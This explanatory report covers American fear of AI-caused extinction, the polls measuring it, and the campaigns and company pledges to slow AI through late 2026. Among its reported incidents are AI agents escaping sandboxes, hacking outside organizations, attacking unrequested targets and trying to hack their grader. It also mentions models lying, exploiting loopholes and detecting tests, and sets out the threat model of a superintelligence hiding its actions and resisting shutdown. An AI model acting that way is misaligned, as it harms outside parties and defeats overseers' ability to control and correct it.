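# American public fear of human extinction from AI and its part in the national debate

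## What Americans fear from AI and how it became a national issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming or research. Since 2023, scientists, company executives and politicians in the United States have warned that it could cause human extinction. Most Americans polled in September 2026 said they saw at least some risk of AI destroying humanity. By then the subject had reached Congress, the White House and the campaign for the November midterm elections. Americans disagree about whether the danger is real and, if it is, who should deal with it.

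### The feared outcome

The fear is about superintelligence, researchers' term for AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Those who fear it expect a company to build it and then lose control of it. The system would keep acting against people's wishes, nobody could switch it off, and it would eventually kill everyone or leave them with no say over their future.

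*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this could involve many systems, not just one, and could also happen gradually as AI gains economic and political influence. The worst outcome is extinction, and extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. "Existential risk" is a wider term, which in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also includes lasting disempowerment and a collapse from which civilization could not recover.

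The usual explanation for why a machine might act against the people who made it is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its makers and users intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing their behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

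Mistakes like these do little harm in a laboratory. The argument for extinction risk is that a superintelligence with a wrong goal would have reason to hide its actions and resist shutdown so that it could reach that goal, even if it hated no one, and that it would outmatch the people trying to stop it. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: the system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use its abilities that way, and be deployed where it can do damage. Experts who find extinction implausible argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Other experts think it is plausible, and there is no agreed method for estimating the probability.

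Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, adds a worry about speed, because each advance can hasten the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic had not reached that point at the time of writing and does not consider it inevitable. But as of May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still mostly decided which problems were worth working on. Anthropic accepts that full self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control, since people who no longer build each new system have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong with it.

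Only a few companies train the most capable models. The leading American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, and Google (through its laboratory, Google DeepMind). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. If one company stops while the others continue, it will quickly lose its place.

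### Other worries about AI

Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control, because the AI does what a person asks, such as helping them commit fraud, break into computers or develop a biological weapon. A system that faithfully obeyed every user would be less likely to run out of control but more useful to a terrorist. The two dangers would overlap if somebody deliberately told an AI system to escape human control, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues take seriously.

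Some worries about AI don't involve superintelligence. People fear for their jobs, their privacy and their children. They also object to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, which use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report from WKAR, describes a bill before the House of Representatives in September 2026 to protect households from the energy costs of data center construction. Campaigners often combine these causes. The same report covers a Washington meeting that drew both a senator worried about AI escaping human control and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

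### Four ways to ask about extinction

Pollsters who want to measure the fear of extinction can put the question in four ways.

- A concern question asks how worried someone is that AI will end the human race.
- A likelihood question asks how probable that outcome is, sometimes within a set number of years.
- A question about the size of the risk asks whether AI poses a major risk to humanity, a minor one or none.
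- A salience question asks how important the issue is next to others, such as prices, health care or immigration.

One person can give answers that seem to conflict. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in fifty chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She may well be very worried, because that is a terrible chance of everybody dying. She might call the outcome "unlikely" but also a major risk, and still vote on the price of groceries. Advocates and opponents could both quote her accurately as evidence that the public is alarmed or calm.

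Small changes in a poll's wording matter too. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens "humanity's future." Respondents might have taken that phrase to mean extinction, but they might equally have been thinking of mass unemployment. "AI could destroy humanity" is more exact, but it also covers a war or man-made plague in which people use AI to do the destroying, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a respondent fears losing control of AI.

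### Who answers the polls

A poll of a thousand people is useful only if they resemble the wider population. The most dependable way to find such people is a probability sample, drawn at random from a list of names, addresses or telephone numbers that covers nearly the whole population. Even this method is imperfect. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* notes that a pollster knows the chance of selecting each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part.

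Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster. Their members are volunteers who answered a social media advertisement, signed up on a website or wanted the rewards some sites offer for taking surveys. Pollsters weight the answers so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. YouGov, a large polling company, runs an opt-in panel. Pew Research Center reports that CBS News and Politico also used opt-in panels ahead of the 2020 presidential election, while the Associated Press and Pew itself used panels recruited offline.

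Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability panels with three opt-in ones. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults across the six panels and checked the answers against high-quality government data on 28 subjects. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in panels by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average, but they came close on how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Nobody can check a poll about fear of extinction in the same way, because no official record shows how many Americans have that fear. Repeated polls by one company are easier to trust on the direction of change than on the level, since a panel that leans one way this year will probably lean the same way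 next year.

The margin of error is the range around a poll's result within which the true figure probably lies. Public Wise's *Research 101* quotes Pew's explanation of the usual standard, which is that if a pollster repeated a survey 100 times, 95 of the results should fall within the margin. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, this is 3.1 points. Halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin on the change between two such polls is about 4.4 points, because each poll has its own error, so a rise from 50% to 53% could be chance.

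The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not the effects of loaded wording or of people refusing to answer. Its formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels lack, so some opt-in polls report no margin. One expert interviewed by PBS regards a missing margin as a red flag.

### From an open letter to the midterms

The main events run as follows.

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems.
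- 30 May 2023: AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put their names to a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- 22 October 2025: Hundreds of public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).
- July 2026: OpenAI admitted that one of its AI agents had escaped from a security test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, an incident covered by Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.
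- 9 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", the phrase in the headline of Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).
- 15 September 2026: Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both demanded curbs on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
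- 3 November 2026: Americans voted in the midterm elections, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties had spoken to voters' worries about AI.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, as set out in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

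*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. If the companies could not quickly agree to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. The companies continued training. The letter's concerns included machines spreading propaganda and taking over all jobs, and "loss of control of our civilization", as well as extinction. More than 31,000 people have signed, and The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the early signatories. Some accounts date the letter to 29 March, perhaps because Bengio and others signed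 that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The May statement was much shorter. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause or law, so people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the most cited scientists in the field, joined him. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

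People have disagreed ever since about what the executives' signatures show. Some think the people who know the technology best were admitting how dangerous it is. Others suspect that the companies were advertising their products by calling them powerful enough to end the world, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Coxon was still responding to this suspicion when he left Anthropic three years later, insisting that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

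The demands made since then differ. A slowdown means developing AI less quickly, a pause means stopping for a time or until a condition is met, and a ban forbids a kind of AI outright. The October 2025 petition calls for a pause with hard conditions, though reporters called it a ban. The wording in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) allows the prohibition to end once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. Sanders went further at the Washington assembly and promised a bill to forbid superintelligence permanently.

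### The positions and the open questions

Sanders thinks the fear should drive law. Amodei and Altman think their companies can manage the danger with help from government. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, puts competition with China first and thinks a moratorium would hand China the lead. Others think talk of extinction misleads the public. On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". His AI adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in 2025, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

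Few politicians fit neatly into one camp. Trump's administration also cites the race with China in its arguments. Bannon wants to restrict AI companies and expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories, but denies being a "doomer".

The camps disagree about facts as well as values, and there is evidence on five of the factual disputes. How common the fear is depends on which of the four questions a pollster asked. How much it matters to voters is harder to establish, because respondents can say they are worried without weighing AI against other issues, as voters must. The fear could have grown because of what AI systems did in 2026, warnings from insiders, organized campaigning, or some mixture. Opponents of data centers may fear superintelligence or simply dislike their electricity bills. The fifth dispute is whether the fear changes law. In the week of the Washington assembly, the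 AI bill closest to a House vote dealt with the cost of electricity.

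## The case for slowing or stopping AI

Some people outside the AI companies think the fear of extinction is justified and that law should follow from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, defend the most extreme version of this view. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. Later that year four of their MIRI colleagues worked out a policy to match. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The reasoning has four steps:

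1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what people want.
3. Competition stops any one company from waiting until somebody does know.
4. Governments therefore have to stop all the companies at once.

### The argument for a halt

Few people dispute that companies are trying to build machines that surpass people at every mental task, and many AI laboratories say openly that this is their goal. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues expected progress to speed up once AI could do AI research, and they cited independent experts whose median estimates of when it could ranged from 2028 to 2033. Six months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, so this part of the argument has held up well.

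The claim about control is harder to establish. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not yet solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that the developers tried to block, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Companies can patch such faults after release, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal might kill everyone before anyone could fix it. It might do so deliberately, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival.

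Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would be fatal if somebody built it under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, not that every possible superintelligence would be. The reviewer who spells this out in *Book Review* agrees with them but would add "probably" before "dies". A more critical reviewer in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls the thesis unproven. That reviewer thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle these questions, and the reviewer suspects that nobody could do so conclusively.

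Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for it. Societies already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for instance, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. To show that 10% is a mainstream figure, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. They also quote Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10 to 25%. But Bengio and Amodei were talking about catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so these numbers don't quite show that a 10% chance of extinction is a mainstream estimate. Even a much smaller chance of extinction would justify expensive precautions if they worked.

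Competition explains why people who fear the technology keep building it. All the companies might be safer if they all stopped, but one that stops alone loses its place and hardly reduces the danger. Elon Musk, for example, gave the Future of Life Institute early support, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, and later founded his own AI company, xAI. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

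All this could justify something milder than a halt, such as licensing or safety tests. The MIRI writers have answers to several milder plans.

- **A single international laboratory.** In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can.
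- **Government licensing.** Regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either.
- **Pausing later, when the danger is clearer.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.
- **Using AI to solve alignment.** Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

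The argument against using AI to help make AI safe is the weakest, since some system might be capable enough to help and still weak enough to control. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

### The October 2025 statement

Most public support for a halt has gathered around a much shorter text than the treaty, the October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organized. According to Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, the statement's prohibition could be lifted only if most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if there were "strong public buy-in".

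The statement would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. It sets no test for scientific agreement or public support and names no body to judge them, so the prohibition might last five years or forever. It also doesn't cover AI short of superintelligence, so people who disagree about nearly everything else to do with AI could sign it.

Bengio and five Nobel laureates, including Hinton, signed. So did Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the businessman Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and two former national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. On the right, the signatories included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters. By the end of 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed.

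### From New Orleans to the Pro-Human Assembly

The institute then tried to turn the list of names into a movement. In early January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel, including church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics, progressive organizers and pro-Trump commentators. The organizers kept the guest list secret until people arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

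The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute published in March. One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions. Others would require an off-switch on powerful systems and forbid designs that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

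These numbers don't show how many signatories fear extinction, because most of the principles are about other things, such as children, monopolies, privacy and legal liability. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed only "the spirit" of the text and added its own statement. The institute wants people to recognize AI's limits and not to accept that its adoption is inevitable. A union that doubts AI can replace skilled workers has little reason to expect AI to outwit humanity, but it may still want controls on the same companies.

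The Pro-Human Assembly brought this coalition to Washington on 15 September 2026, again at the Future of Life Institute's invitation. WKAR reported nearly 300 people in the ballroom, while the institute says the event brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates. The scheduled speakers, listed in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), included the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoğlu and the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers.

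Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. He also demanded a complete ban on superintelligence, the aim of a bill he was sponsoring with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and he wanted Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he told the audience (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He also warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

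Casar compared uncontrollable AI to an airliner that ignores its pilots, which no government would allow to fly. He admitted that he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist, and said the time for that had passed.

Bannon spoke straight after Sanders and shared his contempt for the technology companies, but his demands were quite different. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he demanded the United States "quarantine" the whole business of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. He wanted the president to act by executive order because he thought Congress would take too long. In an interview for NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he suggested a permanent regulator something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which once oversaw American nuclear power. He also distrusted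 AI companies that ask for regulation, since new rules could shield the largest from competition and leave the public bearing their financial risks.

### Conservative and religious voices

Many conservatives in the coalition argue from human dignity and hardly mention the odds of extinction. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the assembly that God had given people dominion over the planet, so they should use technology as a tool and not become tools for AI. His main worry was unemployment, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders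 and I agree on AI*, one of Beck's co-authors shares Sanders's alarm about lost jobs, privacy and unaccountable technology executives.

Yudkowsky would no longer object to superintelligence if it were proven safe. Roy and Toscano might still object, because even a perfectly obedient machine could take over people's work and family roles. They therefore have a reason to support a ban even if they think extinction is unlikely, and their support may last longer.

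The Catholic Church has also taken up the subject. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, signed the October statement. Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted a gathering of Nobel laureates that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of the encyclical. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes the laureates' demand to prevent fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". They did not ask for a general halt, and their demand would allow a company to automate its research if it could show that people could monitor and stop the process.

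### Where the coalition splits

| | What should stop | For how long | Policy toward China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | None in the statement |
| Sanders | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence | The pause until a regulator is working; the ban permanently | A treaty |
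| Bannon | No halt to American development | He wants time to set up a regulator | Cut off technology and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research leading toward superintelligence | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Joint leadership of a worldwide halt |

NPR reports that Bannon has demanded a slowdown but does not want to halt American AI development. Yet he signed a statement that would forbid American companies to develop superintelligence. These positions are compatible if companies can keep improving AI and stop safely short of superintelligence, but the MIRI writers think nobody knows where that point is.

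Bannon's plan to expel Chinese researchers would also hurt American laboratories. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Sending people like them to China would give their skills to the country Bannon wants to hold back. It would also make it harder to get a treaty, which Sanders and the MIRI writers both think is essential.

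People focused on AI safety disagree about tactics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes incrementalists who prefer moderate language because it keeps academics, companies and officials listening. MIRI's staff believe the public is tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if somebody put the case bluntly. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that any result short of an international treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The pause on advanced AI that Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed the day after the assembly would fall short of that standard.

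### Whether a halt would hold abroad

Mike Johnson's objection, that China would take the lead, is the most serious one that supporters of a halt face, and the MIRI writers concede much of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that a pact between the two countries, if not enforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up with them. On these estimates, an American ban could not prevent superintelligence by itself. Sanders also told the assembly that "none of this can just happen in the United States alone".

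Casar replies that acting first would help because Chinese models benefit from American technology, so stronger American safeguards could slow Chinese development too. Export controls could slow it further. He also thinks that rules at home are the best way to convince Beijing that Washington is serious about a deal. This might stretch the six months, but Casar did not estimate by how much.

The MIRI writers argue that a halt needs no trust if each side can check the other's computers. Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of their supplement. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds one of the essential machines. Another country would probably need more than a decade to copy that supply chain. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips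 in 2025, and a data center of that size uses as much power as a small city and is visible from space. A government could hide one inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but a site with 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel every day.

The draft treaty would work through limits on training. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.

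- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored building.

The treaty's upper limit would be strict. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times that limit.

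Better methods would weaken any such limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's total. Eventually home computers would be enough. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well, which is much harder to inspect than buildings. Enforcement would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. The drafters admit they cannot predict how well this would work.

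Supporters of a treaty also have to show that Beijing would sign. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their opposed ideologies. In spring 2026 he held a discussion on Capitol Hill about the risks of advanced AI with American researchers and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. The discussion showed that some Chinese experts share the concern, but neither Xue nor Zeng could commit the Chinese government. The Reagan comparison is also imperfect because he and Gorbachev gave up missiles that inspectors could count and kept other nuclear weapons to deter each other. Under a superintelligence treaty, a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage.

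Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a country would gain nothing by cheating if the AI it built killed its own people too. They think governments would be much less likely to run secret projects once leaders understood that they and their families would die. The treaty's survival therefore depends on leaders accepting the claim about control that the Lawfare reviewer calls unproven, since a Chinese or American leader who thought the danger was small would still be tempted to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and building confidence between governments, while political support grows. If a country refused to stop, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting its work. The full draft of the treaty lists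 cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military action against AI infrastructure among these.

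## AI companies that warn about their own products

Several heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and share much of MIRI's fear, but they reject a halt. They expect somebody to build superhuman AI whatever any one company does, and they want careful developers to stay in the lead while slowing down together.

### Why they build what they fear

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives the fullest account of this reasoning. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest route to new treatments for disease. He soon decided that it would also bring serious risks, and he wondered whether to work on it at all. He concluded that the probability of disaster depends on developers' choices. In his view, the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how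 well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

If so, it matters a great deal who the developers are. A cautious company that dropped out would lose its influence over the others and leave its place to a less cautious rival or, worse, an authoritarian state.

Amodei calls that influence the Race to the Top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. There is a little outside evidence for the effect. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic promised not to release AI above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.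 Those two companies may have had other reasons.

TIME also describes an early test of the idea. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing, because Amodei didn't want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said it was "not totally clear-cut". The episode supports his belief that one company's restraint does not stop the others. He also admits that his strategy, the Race to the Top, works best for the leading company, but that a company that pulls ahead makes the whole field move faster.

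### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model develops its basic abilities. He spent most of his three-year career at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces almost in full. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed their fear in private.

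Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads Coxon's complaint to be that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it. Coxon did not say that either company's safety work was fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would eventually have to "cut corners" if it kept racing. He also thought that models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they now detect when researchers are testing them.

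Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left, and had moved from pretraining to safety research just a week earlier. But he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His description of what insiders believe would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but colleagues who kept their jobs confirmed it.

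Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In another post, he said that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's latest risk report had said. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought.

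These statements are consistent, because Claude could be safe enough today and a system that a later Claude designs could still be deadly in 2032. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a forecast about machines nobody has built, and it is one well-placed person's judgment because there are no past cases to calculate it from. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade", so Hubinger did not clearly endorse Coxon's date.

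*I Agree With Jacob*, a blogger's review of the episode (paddo, 2026), reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". His colleague Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, went much further than Hubinger and put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a joint slowdown, Free Press Journal reports.

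People who reply to a post like Coxon's are probably more worried than the average employee. But more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter in July asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Pachocki and co-founders of Anthropic.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. Amodei had published his own proposal the day before.

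Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had found milder cases of its own, in which Claude hacked three organizations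 during security tests.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a lot. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk, provided that companies spend the time on alignment. His plan has three steps:

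1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
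3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Altman agreed and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" without making any commitment for his company. Both replies appear in Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

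Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger and the need for companies to coordinate, but not about how far to go. Coxon thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### What the companies held back

OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its own researchers. KTVU reports that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized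 behavior.

Anthropic announced on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay, that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

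Amodei announced two other restrictions. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

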